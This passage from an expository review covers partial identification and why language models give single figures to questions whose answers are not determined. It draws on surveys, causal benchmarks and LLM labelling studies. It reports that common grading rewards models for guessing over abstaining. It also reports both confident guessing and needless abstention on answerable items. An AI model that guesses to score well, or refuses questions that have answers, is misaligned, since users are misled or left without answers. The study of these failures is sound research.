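Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that no fixed score can do this. An imprecise forecast is a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In the survey, for example, the probability that a person picked at random from the 100 would say yes is between 0.42 and 0.72. Suppose we then learn the person's answer and score the forecast against it.

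The impossibility follows from comparing two forecasters. Ana knows that 60 of the 100 people would say yes, so her honest forecast is 0.60. Ben has only the survey, so his is 0.42 to 0.72. A score that strictly favours honesty must give Ana a better average result for "0.60" than for "0.42 to 0.72" when the true probability is 0.60. It must also give Ben an average result at least as good for his range as for "0.60", whatever the true probability within that range. These requirements contradict each other when the true probability is 0.60, which is in Ben's range.

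Singh and colleagues show that a score can avoid penalising honesty only by giving every forecast the same result, which makes it useless. They also discuss earlier impossibility results from 2012, 2015 and 2017. In the 2015 paper, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler pointed out that the compromises these results force can reward false precision, as the interval score did with the guess of 0.58 to 0.62.

Singh and colleagues get round the problem by randomizing the scoring. The scorer announces in advance that it will pick a random weight w between 0 and 1, convert the reported range from l to u into the single forecast (1 − w)l + wu, and score that forecast as usual. Ben does not know w when he reports his range. His score depends almost entirely on the lower end if w is close to 0 and on the upper end if w is close to 1, so he does best by reporting both correctly. A fixed weight would not work because,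 for example, if the scorer always used the midpoint, "0.57" and "0.42 to 0.72" would get the same score.

This solution assumes that Ben applies the same weight to his own range of beliefs when he decides what to report, and nothing in the survey requires him to. The impossibility result doesn't affect tests with a known identified set, because we can compare the reply with the set directly. It matters when we judge or train models using only real outcomes, because a fixed score may then teach them to replace honest ranges with narrow guesses.

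### A fair test item

A good item for language models would avoid sampling error and have an answer key that anyone can check. For example:

*A town has 10,000 adults. A researcher asks all of them the same yes-or-no question. 7,000 reply truthfully, and 4,200 of those say yes. The other 3,000 do not reply, but each would answer either yes or no. What percentage of the town's adults would say yes?*

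The identified set is 42 to 72 percent. The researcher asked everyone, so no confidence interval is needed. The large number of people makes it easy to recognise a model that computes one anyway, because the usual formula gives about 59 to 61 percent, an interval whose overlap with the identified set is only 0.07. With 100 people, the same mistake had an overlap of 0.73.

The item should come in several versions, so that a model cannot succeed by always giving a range or repeating a memorised formula. Each version below adds one fact about the 3,000 people who did not reply.

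| Added fact | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 42 to 72 percent |
| 1,600 of them are over 60 | 42 to 72 percent |
| At least 900 of them would say yes | 51 to 72 percent |
| Exactly 1,200 of them would say yes | 54 percent |

The fact about age is relevant to the topic but doesn't change the bounds, like the additions that misled models in the stroke-score cases. The fact about 900 yeses does change them. A model that still replies "42 to 72 percent" after seeing it has given valid bounds, because they include every possible value, but not sharp ones, because they are 9 percentage points wider than the new fact allows. In the last version, the information determines the answer, so the same reply would be a mistake similar to a false abstention.

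The wording of the request also matters. Asking for "the lowest and highest possible percentages" tests whether a model can compute bounds, but it reveals that there may be no single answer. The question as written above tests whether a model detects the gap and gives a range unprompted. Using both wordings would show which step fails. A model that answers "60 percent" to the plain question and "42 to 72 percent" to the explicit one can compute bounds but does not detect when they are needed.

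Harder items could use the training example, where the Balke–Pearl linear programme gives an answer key of 0.04 to 0.44. A model that ignored the control group would report −0.38 to 0.62, which is valid but 0.60 wider than the answer key.

### Credit for conditional answers

Many sensible replies to the town question would give a single figure with an assumption attached, rather than a range or a refusal. For example, a model might write "60 percent, if the people who did not reply resemble those who did". This is true, and it states an assumption that would determine the figure, so it completes the first two steps. It does not show whether the model could find the bounds. A test should credit the reply for what it gets right instead of scoring it the same as an unqualified "60 percent".

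The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025) offer a precedent. A model that answers an ambiguous question separately for each possible meaning still counts as having abstained, but one that gives a single answer without mentioning the ambiguity does not.

The test-maker can check a conditional answer by adding its condition to the maintained assumptions and computing the identified set again. The answer is correct if the new set contains only the stated value. "60 percent, if half of the non-respondents would say yes" fails, because that condition gives 57 percent. "60 percent, if the town is typical of the country" also fails, because that condition does not specify how non-respondents differ from respondents. The test also needs a rule against circular conditions, since "60 percent, if 60 percent of the adults would say yes" would otherwise pass.

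A model must also present the condition as an assumption, not a fact. "Non-respondents resemble respondents, so the answer is 60 percent" uses the same premise but asserts something the survey does not show. The same applies to estimating the overlap between credit-card debt and car loans. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* describes a common way to get a single value for such an overlap, which is to assume that the two answers are unrelated among people who gave the same answer to a third question. Separate tables linking each answer to the third question cannot confirm this assumption. If it turned out to be false, a conditional answer would still be correct, unlike an unconditional one.

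The same check works for conditions that only narrow the range. If between 30 and 70 percent of the non-respondents would say yes, the share for the whole town is between 51 and 63 percent. If a reply gives both this range with its condition and the unconditional range of 42 to 72 percent, readers who doubt the condition can use the wider range.

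## Why models give a value anyway, and what reduces it

A model that answers "60 percent" to the town question may be following a pattern it learned in training. It may also detect that information is missing and answer anyway. Researchers have proposed both kinds of explanation, and the two kinds suggest different remedies.

### Material in which almost every question has an answer

Published problems usually have solutions. To set the mix of tasks for the realistic exam in CausalDS, Leban and colleagues checked how often effects were identified in their sources based on real studies, and found that they were in 99.6 percent of cases.

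A model that learned from such a mix would have good reason to answer almost every question. Suppose a warning sign, such as a mention of an unrecorded common cause, appears in 90 percent of non-identified questions and 5 percent of identified ones. If only 0.4 percent of all questions are non-identified, 93 percent of the questions with the sign are still identified, so ignoring it is a good policy. On the hard exam, where 28 percent of the tasks are non-identified, that share would fall to 12.5 percent, and a model that ignored the sign would usually be wrong to give a value when it appeared.

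The 99.6 percent figure is indirect evidence, because it describes the sources for a benchmark rather than the text that any model trained on. A general habit of answering also doesn't fit the pattern of errors. With that habit, models would fail to abstain on every kind of non-identified question and would never abstain wrongly. But most models handled some kinds well, failed mainly on instruments, and wrongly abstained on front-door problems. A narrower habit fits these errors better. Textbooks present instruments as a way to identify effects, so models may have learned to give an estimate whenever a question mentions an instrument.

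Some datasets may teach models to answer questions that lack necessary information. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked 50 questions from each of two widely used causal benchmarks, CLadder and CaLM, for missing conditions, ambiguous wording and wrong answers. They found problems in eight of the CLadder questions and four of the CaLM questions. Another group had already turned part of CLadder into training data.

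Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not remove every error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model that closely matches the statistics of its training text will still invent some arbitrary facts, even if the text contains no errors. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong before any further training. This result gives no reason to expect errors about the fruit prices, because a general rule settles whether those are determined, and a model can learn a rule without having seen the particular problem.

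### Grading that gives nothing for abstaining

Further training should correct many of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading hinders this. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. For example, if an apple and a pear cost 5 together and each price is a positive whole number, the apple has four possible prices. If these are equally likely, choosing one at random earns a quarter of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this grading.

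If a wrong answer instead loses L points, answering earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 75 percent for 3 and 90 percent for 9. The researchers propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tried this on 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The net score below is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.

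| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Net score, penalty not stated | Net score, penalty stated | Net score, penalty stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, even though it improves every net score. This shows how grading can discourage abstention, but it doesn't show that grading caused the models' existing behavior, because nobody retrained them under the new rule. Incentives also may not be the whole problem, because at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the prompt stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by never answering.

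The theoretical argument assumes that abstaining always earns no credit. In CausalDS and ClinDet-Bench, abstaining is the right answer to some questions, but models still fail to abstain. Grading can explain those errors only if a habit of answering everything carries over from other tests. Kimi K2.6 gave an example of this when it guessed what a course marker would expect. But an incentive to answer everything cannot explain why, on the hard exam, GPT-5.5 abstained wrongly more often than it failed to abstain when it should have.

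*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human ratings, like exams, encourages this habit, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

Even perfect incentives of this kind would not teach a model to check whether the given information determines a quantity. A penalty for errors is useful because it teaches a model when a guess is worth making, but a guess can be worth making even when the quantity is not determined. For example, if experience of similar couples gives a 70 percent chance that Ana earns more than Ben, a model facing a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer should answer "Ana", even though the total fits either answer.

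### A signal that does not control the reply

A model might also detect that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts responsible for this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, some came with a passage that omitted the answer, and others needed several steps but lacked a supporting document.

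Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers listed the tokens that begin replies such as "I don't know" and calculated

Δ = (highest score of any other token) − (highest score of an abstention token).

A positive Δ means that the model is about to answer, and the sign of Δ matched the eventual reply in 97.6 percent of cases. If we pick one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, Δ is higher for the answerable one about 81 percent of the time. The models therefore had some information about which questions were answerable. Yet Δ was positive on 11 to 41 percent of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model.

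Since Δ is roughly a sum of contributions from the model's internal components, the researchers could look for the components that affected it. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. They labelled a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. These components made up about 5 percent of a typical model. The commitment-promoting components tended to be in earlier layers, and the abstention-promoting components acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

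Nguyen and colleagues amplified each of the two groups by a factor of up to three to test what the groups do. The decision signal in the last column follows from the two error rates.

| Intervention | False abstentions | Missed abstentions | Decision signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% | 0.38 |
| Amplify commitment components | 21.0% | 41.8% | 0.37 |
| Amplify abstention components | 41.5% | 19.7% | 0.39 |

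The amplification changed how often the models answered but hardly changed how well they chose when to answer. The names of the two groups are also somewhat misleading, because switching off the commitment components made the models answer more often.

Reading the components worked much better than amplifying them. The researchers trained a small classifier on the components' contributions to decide whether the model should answer. Correct decisions rose from 69.2 to 81.4 percent, which implies a decision signal of about 0.63, and false abstentions fell from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. A similar classifier that read randomly chosen other components got 69.4 percent right, averaged over the ten models. An existing detector that reads a model's full activations got 79.2 percent, so most of the useful information is available without locating the circuit. The classifier also improved decisions on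 two question sets it had not trained on, by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

These experiments used small models and mostly questions with a missing fact, so their results may not carry over to causal identification. In CausalDS, Claude Opus 4.8 once wrote that an effect was not identified and then estimated it, which looks like the same failure. But Gemma 4 asserted that an instrument identified the average effect. If it never worked out that the effect was not identified, a stronger link between its internal signals and its reply would not have helped.

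### Prompts that ask for caution

A cautious prompt may make a model abstain more on all questions alike, as the amplification did. Rewording the prompt had this effect on the silent models in SILICA, but not on most models in ClinDet-Bench.

The stated penalties in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues also made models more selective about which questions they answered. All four net scores were positive before the prompt mentioned a penalty, and abstaining at random would have moved them towards zero. The scores rose instead, so the models must have withheld a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. However, the questions tested factual recall, and a model can detect that its recall is unreliable without being able to tell whether a set of equations determines a price.

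Permission to abstain may do little to stop weak models from inventing answers. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about made-up species and told them that they could reply "NA" if a species was unknown. The models invented an answer in 33.6 percent of cases, from 0.5 percent for GPT-5 nano to 92 percent for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Because every species was made up, a model that always replied "NA" would have had a perfect score.

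### When reasoning helps

The evidence on whether reasoning helps seems contradictory. AbstentionBench (2025) is subtitled "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions", and Nguyen and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that longer reasoning does not reliably make models abstain when they should. But in the 2026 tests, reasoning made models much better at telling when the information determined the answer. These models included GPT-5.4 on logic problems, GPT-5.5 on pairs of medical cases and Qwen3-235B in SILICA.

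Much of the conflict probably comes from differences between the questions. In the 2026 tests, a model can use the prompt and some well-known rules to work out whether the answer is determined, and writing out the steps helps. An example from Kalai and colleagues shows the same difference outside identification. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly. But writing out steps would not reveal an unlisted birthday, and AbstentionBench includes questions like this, where a reasoning trace gives the model no new facts.

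A trace can also make matters worse by letting a model build an answer on an assumed value. o3-mini did this in TreeCut, and so did the models that filled in missing test results in ClinDet-Bench. Other differences may matter too. The 2026 tests used newer models, and their prompts usually said that the answer might be undetermined. All of these changed at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

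Processing more text also doesn't mean that a model has checked whether the information determines the quantity. On the realistic exam in CausalDS, K2-MoVA used about 456,000 tokens per task, counting text re-sent at each step, while GPT-6 Astra used about 5,100. Yet Astra was right about twice as often in the cases that involved abstention.

### Training on generated causal problems

If published problems contain too few non-identified cases, a program can generate more. Dai and colleagues built UniCo, a generator that produces 18 types of causal question and computes the answers exactly. One type concerns whether an effect is identifiable from a given graph. They trained three small models on 66,603 examples and tested them on new ones.

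| Model | Identifiability, before | Identifiability, after | Front-door questions, before | Front-door questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% | 83.7% | 44.9% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 79.8% | 44.2% | 78.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.2% | 73.7% | 37.8% | 73.5% |

After training, all three did better on identifiability than the untrained Qwen3-32B, which got 71.9 percent right. The improvement on front-door questions is also encouraging, because those questions caused many of the false abstentions in CausalDS. But accuracy alone does not show whether the remaining identifiability errors are missed abstentions or false ones.

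UniCo's training also never shows a model declining a request for a number, because every question that asks for one supplies all the information needed to calculate it. A model trained this way could learn to reply "not identifiable" when asked about identifiability and still give a number whenever asked for one. CauGym, another generator, includes a set of questions with too little information, for which the only accepted reply is a label meaning that a condition is missing.

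Models can even learn the wrong method from generated problems. Dai and colleagues found that, before filtering, a simpler calculation gave the right answer to 57.9 percent of their questions about interventions and counterfactuals. For example, the difference between treated and untreated people often equalled the treatment effect. A model trained on such problems could learn to report the 34-point gap in the tutoring data as the effect of tutoring. Filtering cut the share of such questions to 37.9 percent, and a model trained on the filtered data scored 1.7 points higher than one trained on the same amount of unfiltered data.

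The benefit of training also carries over only partly to questions in a different form. Training on one of three forms (mathematical symbols, computer code or stories) raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points on that form but only 7.6 points on the other two. A model that learns from symbols to judge whether the information determines a quantity may therefore not do so when the question is written as a story.

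### Estimating the chance of being right

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to judge whether they have enough evidence to answer. Their method, SuffiCE, shows a model different parts of the evidence for one question. The model answers several times with each part, and training adjusts the probability that it chooses "answer" over "seek more information" to match the share of those answers that were correct.

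The researchers tested four models on two sets of medical diagnoses and one set of multi-step factual questions. In one test, Kimi K2.6 had to choose among four abdominal diseases. Before training, in about 69 percent of pairs of one case it got right and one it got wrong, it was more confident about the one it got right. After training, this rose to 84 percent. Rescaling the original confidence could not have produced this improvement, because rescaling leaves the order of the cases unchanged.

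SuffiCE therefore measures something useful, but it isn't identification. Li, Shung and Stadie call evidence sufficient to the extent that a particular model answers correctly from it, so the same evidence can be enough for one model and not for another. Whether a quantity is identified does not depend on who is answering. The two ideas can come apart in both directions:

| | Model is usually right | Model is usually wrong |
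|---|---|---|
| Identified | The couple's average income | A price at the end of a chain too long for the model |
| Not identified | A diagnosis that most patients with these symptoms have | Ana's exact income |

For the long chain, the model should get help with the calculation, because more facts would not help. For the common diagnosis, answering may be reasonable if an error would do little harm, but the model should call the diagnosis likely rather than established.

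The method also needs known right answers. The school's records cannot provide a success rate for answers about the effect of tutoring, because nobody observes that effect directly. A simulation can provide one, but it would depend on how the designer chose the unobserved effects, as the interval score did in the town survey.

### Handing the check to a program

Once someone has written the facts as equations, a few lines of code can apply the row-space test, so a language model doesn't need to calculate the rank. For causal graphs, Leban and colleagues used two existing programs, DoWhy and y0, to decide which effects in CausalDS were identified. Showing that an effect is not identified requires a complete identification algorithm, which can establish that no valid formula exists. A program that only verifies proposed formulas can't establish this, no matter how many it rejects.

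Such a program could prevent many of the errors in CausalDS, because the models usually went wrong in working out what the graph implied, and the program would do that for them. But the models made these errors even though they had a command line, so developers would have to build the check in as a fixed step instead of letting the model decide when to run it.

The model would still have to describe the problem correctly. If it leaves motivation out of the tutoring graph, the program will report that the effect is identified, and the calculation will give 34 points. The stories in CausalDS make this step unusually easy because automated audits ensured that they stated every arrow. Ordinary descriptions have had no such audit. Even for CausalDS, the first round of generation abandoned 146 of 895 attempts because it found no variable names that suited the graph. Names often suggest causal links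 that the graph does not contain.

The model must also have the program check the right quantity. A program can correctly confirm that the voucher data identify the effect among compliers, and the model can then misreport that effect as the effect on the whole school.

Omitting an assumption or adding one can lead to the wrong result. A rank calculation ignores the restriction to whole-number prices that gave the fruit problem a single answer, so a model relying on it would wrongly abstain. If the model adds an unstated assumption that the treatment effect is constant, the program will include it in the calculation and return a single number.

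Finally, the model has to distinguish missing information from normal findings. If the language model in Vera Zúñiga's system for emergency cases marks an unmentioned finding as absent instead of unknown, the program cannot detect that a question is needed.

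## Relying on inferences that models draw

A user who asks a model for a figure often sees only the figure. If the quantity is not identified, there is a short argument that this is not enough:

1. A single value for a quantity that is not identified rests on an assumption that the question did not supply.
2. A reader who cannot see that assumption cannot judge the value.
3. A trustworthy inference therefore states the assumption or gives the bounds.

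Almost by definition, a model needs an added assumption to justify a single value for an undetermined quantity. At least two values fit the given information, so something else must rule out all but one. In the town survey, answering "60 percent" assumes that non-respondents resemble respondents. A model could also pick a value at random, but then nothing supports it.

Greater intelligence does not remove this need for an assumption, though it might help in choosing one. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, expect current kinds of AI to be no better than people at finding credible assumptions about missing data. Their forecast is uncertain because it is based mainly on how published machine-learning methods handle missing data rather than on tests of models.

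The claim that readers must see the assumption is easier to dispute. We often trust a source because of its record, without knowing how it works. For example, we can check election forecasts against results. But a record requires cases where we later learned the truth, and the school has none for the effect of tutoring.

### Incredible certitude

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions, and distinguishes several kinds. Conventional certitude is a prediction that people generally accept but is not necessarily true. Dominitz and Manski's leading example is the habit of assuming that data are missing at random, which is also the assumption behind the reply "60 percent". Dueling certitudes are contradictory predictions based on different assumptions. Suppose one model reports that tutoring raises the pass rate by 34 points and another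 reports 10. If neither states its assumptions, the head teacher sees a contradiction but cannot tell that the two figures rest on different assumptions about whether motivation matters.

Manski attributes the habit to incentives, since the scientific community and the public reward strong conclusions. Tests that give no credit for abstaining create a similar incentive for language models.

A defender of single answers might reply that we should choose the simplest explanation that fits the data. The economist Milton Friedman gave roughly this advice in 1953, but conceded that the choice is partly arbitrary. Manski knows of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. For the tutoring data, the simplest explanation leaves out motivation and attributes the whole 34-point gap to tutoring.

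A model can also claim too little. Dominitz and Manski suggest the word "nihilist" for someone who disregards credible information. A model that answered the town question with "anywhere from 0 to 100 percent" would make this mistake, because it would be ignoring the 7,000 replies.

### Correct, unbiased and decisive

In *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, Venugopal (2026) conjectures that when a prompt leaves several answers open, no reply can be strongly correct, strictly unbiased and decisive at once. A reply is strongly correct if it follows from the premises, strictly unbiased if it favours no answer without support from the premises, and decisive if it gives a concrete answer.

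In Venugopal's example, two students are candidates for a scholarship. One has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and the other has 8.7 and severe need. Choosing the first student assumes that merit matters more, and choosing the second assumes that need does. Asking which matters more is correct and unbiased but does not produce a decision.

Under these definitions, correctness and decisiveness conflict even without considering bias. If two answers fit the premises, neither follows from them, so any decisive reply is incorrect. The trilemma therefore reduces to a choice between saying only what follows from the premises and naming one answer.

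Venugopal's solution is to accept conditionally correct replies, meaning those that follow from the premises together with a stated criterion. An example is "The first student if merit comes first, the second if need does." Calling the two students equally deserving would not qualify, because the premises don't support equality either. Similarly, answering "about 57 percent" to the town question assumes that half of the non-respondents would say yes, even though the answer may look neutral.

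The scholarship question is missing a value judgment, which no further fact about the students would supply, while the town question is missing 3,000 answers. For a quantity like the one in the town question, a model can also give a range that follows from the information. The range favours no value inside it but still excludes many others, so the reply can be correct, unbiased and useful.

### Acting on a range

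People often have to act before anyone can identify the quantity. In the earlier drug example, the average effect on recovery lies between −0.35 and 0.65, so the drug could help or harm, but a health service must still decide how many patients to treat.

One method is to minimise the greatest possible regret. The regret of a choice is how much worse its result is than that of the best choice, given the true effect. If the service treats everyone and the effect is −0.35, it loses 35 recoveries per 100 patients compared with treating no one. If it treats no one and the effect is 0.65, it loses 65 per 100 compared with treating everyone.

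Now suppose the service treats a share p of the patients. If the drug harms, the regret is at most 0.35p, because only treated patients suffer. If the drug helps, it is at most 0.65(1 − p), because only untreated patients miss out. Raising p increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

0.35p = 0.65(1 − p), which gives p = 0.65.

| Share treated | Greatest regret if the drug harms | Greatest regret if the drug helps | Maximum regret |
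|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 65% | 0.2275 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| 100% | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

Treating 65 percent caps the loss at about 23 recoveries per 100 patients. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. When outcomes are missing, the general rule in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) is to treat everyone alike only if one treatment is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

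Other reasonable criteria give different answers. The maximin criterion ranks choices by their worst possible outcome. At least 35 percent of patients recover if everyone takes the drug, and at least 20 percent if no one does, so a maximin planner treats everyone. A planner who considers every effect between −0.35 and 0.65 equally likely expects an average effect of 0.15 and also treats everyone. Planners who agree to minimise regret can still disagree about how to measure it. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares the regret, which gives large losses more weight, and finds that the best rule then always treats only a fraction of the population, however narrow the identified set is.

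Splitting the patients is not always an option, since a doctor may have only one patient, and some people object to treating identical patients differently. If the service has to treat everyone or no one, minimax regret favours treating everyone, because the maximum regret is 0.35, compared with 0.65 for treating no one. Where a split is acceptable and the service picks the 65 percent at random, comparing the two groups also identifies the treatment's effect for later decisions, provided the patients comply.

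The service can use these criteria to decide what to do without first settling on one value for the effect, so the need to act is not a reason to hide the range. If a model reported only the 30-point difference in recovery rates, the service would not learn that treating everyone might lead to 35 fewer recoveries per 100 patients.

### Asking for a best guess

Some users would rather have the model's best guess than apply a decision rule. One way to produce a guess is to assign probabilities to the non-respondents' possible answers and take the average. Dominitz and Manski object that researchers often have little credible basis for choosing such probabilities.

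Their objection is weaker where there is relevant experience. Pollsters could follow up people who did not respond, and compare polls with election results, to learn how much non-respondents usually differ from respondents. Dominitz and Manski suggest this themselves, and they discuss a study of 4,221 state-level polls from 1998 to 2014. Using such evidence still requires assuming that the present resembles the past, but a reader can examine that assumption if the model states it.

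A model can also give a guess and a range together: "Between 42 and 72 percent. My best guess is 60, assuming that people who did not reply resemble those who did." The user still gets the number they asked for, so their request for a guess doesn't justify leaving out the range or the assumption.

### Whether people use expressions of uncertainty

Readers might ignore the range and remember only the guess. The evidence on this is indirect, because the available experiments test verbal hedges and single answers, not ranges.

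The results for hedges are mixed. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reviews studies in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made users more likely to check an answer and less likely to rely on a wrong one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), however, cites a result in which hedging lowered users' confidence and their acceptance of answers without improving accuracy. Users may have become more sceptical of both right and wrong answers, much as some cautious prompts make a model abstain on every kind of question.

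Readers also have to decide for themselves how strong a hedge is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested advice from an AI system on whether someone was more likely to be over or under 21. The results suggest that people may not treat such advice as evidence of a definite strength, and that their response depends on whether it confirms what they already believed. "Between 42 and 72 percent" is at least more precise than "I'm not sure" because it rules out values outside that range, though readers may not use that information.

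The evidence is stronger on what happens when a model gives a single answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions on which the model's advice was almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, they declined 36 percent of questions without AI and 6 percent when they could consult it.

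Financial incentives only partly corrected this. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 for each wrong one. For them, access to the model reduced the share of right answers from 33 to 17 percent, while average confidence rose from 38 to 74. In another experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and participants with money at stake declined 7 percent of the questions instead of 39.

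The film questions had definite answers, so they did not test non-identification, and the researchers deliberately made the advice unreliable. Still, the results suggest that we can't count on users to notice when a model should have abstained. A confident figure may even stop people from abstaining when they otherwise would have. That makes disclosure more important, although it does not show that a range would work better.

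### Agreement among models

Researchers also use models to produce data, for example by asking them to label thousands of texts. Agreement among several models, or among repeated answers from one model, does not prove that the labels are right. Chen and colleagues show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* why agreement alone does not identify how common a trait is.

Suppose three models label a large set of comments as toxic or harmless. They agree on every comment and mark 40 percent as toxic. If all three are always right, 40 percent of the comments are toxic. But they could have produced the same labels by reacting to swear words that are equally common in toxic and harmless comments. In that case the labels would be unrelated to toxicity, and the true share could be anything.

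To put this in general terms, let θ be the true share of toxic comments and let u be a pattern of labels, such as "toxic, toxic, harmless". If q₁(u) is how often toxic comments receive that pattern and q₀(u) is how often harmless ones do, the observed frequency is

p(u) = θq₁(u) + (1 − θ)q₀(u).

The data determine only p. If q₁ and q₀ both equal p, the equation holds for every θ from 0 to 1, so the identified set is the whole range. Adding more models or prompts makes the patterns longer but does not change this argument.

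Assuming that toxic comments receive at least as many "toxic" labels on average as harmless ones does not rule out the swear-word explanation, because the two averages could be equal. Requiring toxic comments to receive strictly more would hardly help, because the difference could be as small as we like.

Older methods get a single value by assuming that, once we know the true label, the labellers' errors are unrelated. Perfect agreement would then be strong evidence of accuracy. The assumption is doubtful for language models, which share training text and training methods. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) found that it also fails for repeated answers from one model, and that ignoring the correlation between the answers biased the estimates. They describe the correlation with a single number, which makes the share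 identifiable again, but only if the correlation takes that form.

### What outside evidence of accuracy adds

We can narrow the range without assuming unrelated errors if we know something about a model's accuracy. Suppose it flags at least a share a of toxic texts and clears at least a share b of harmless ones, and it flags a share m of all texts. The toxic texts it flags make up at least aθ of the total, which cannot exceed m, so θ ≤ m/a. It wrongly flags at most a share 1 − b of the harmless texts, so m ≤ θ + (1 − b)(1 − θ). Rearranging gives

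(m + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ m/a.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 1,000 texts that experts had also labelled. GPT-4 flagged 56.2 percent of them as toxic. It correctly classified 79.5 percent of the toxic texts and 87.1 percent of the harmless ones, so the formula puts the share of toxic texts between 50 and 71 percent. The experts labelled 65 percent as toxic.

| Labels used | Bounds on the toxic share |
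|---|---|
| Claude-2 | 16% to 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39% to 73% |
| GPT-4 | 50% to 71% |
| All three, recording which model gave each label | 50% to 71% |
| All three, recording only the number of "toxic" labels | 35% to 73% |

The two less accurate models did not narrow GPT-4's bounds. Counting votes made the range nearly twice as wide, because a count does not show whether a "toxic" label came from the most accurate model or the least accurate. Allowing for sampling error in the accuracy figures widened the narrowest range to 47–74 percent.

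The formula gives a range because it uses only minimum accuracy. If we assumed that GPT-4's error rates were exactly those observed, θ would be (m + b − 1)/(a + b − 1), or 65 percent. That is a stronger assumption, particularly if we apply accuracy figures from one set of texts to another.

Without an outside check, researchers cannot tell how large a model's errors are. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) show that changing the model or the wording of the prompt can alter the size, sign and statistical significance of an economic estimate. They recommend carefully labelling a small sample by hand and using it to correct the model's labels.

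### Texts with more than one defensible label

Correcting models against human labels assumes that the human labels are right. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, question this assumption. They repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three human coders. All but the oldest model agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. (The title uses "observational equivalence" in this looser sense.)

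Models and humans also had trouble with the same texts. In the seven studies where the humans agreed most, the models matched one human's label on 89 percent of the texts where the other two humans agreed, but on only 66 percent of those where they disagreed. Clearer instructions raised agreement among the humans, in one task from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

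For texts that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues use the same method as for missing survey replies. If 24 of 200 texts are ambiguous and 50 of the others are labelled "yes", the share of "yes" texts is between 25 and 37 percent. Unlike a missing reply, an ambiguous text may have no true answer, so the range covers all the defensible ways of labelling the ambiguous texts.

Ambiguous texts can change a study's conclusion. The researchers re-examined which countries present climate change as a security issue in United Nations speeches. They judged 24 of 200 random passages to be ambiguous, and found that defensible changes to the labels could reverse the sign of an estimated difference between groups of countries. Two standard methods gave much more precise estimates, but only because they forced a single label on every passage.

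Reviewing a whole collection by hand is expensive, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among models to predict which texts are ambiguous. They then correct the predictions with a random sample that people have reviewed, because models can agree on one label when another is also defensible, just as they can agree on a wrong label.

### Model predictions that narrow missing-data bounds

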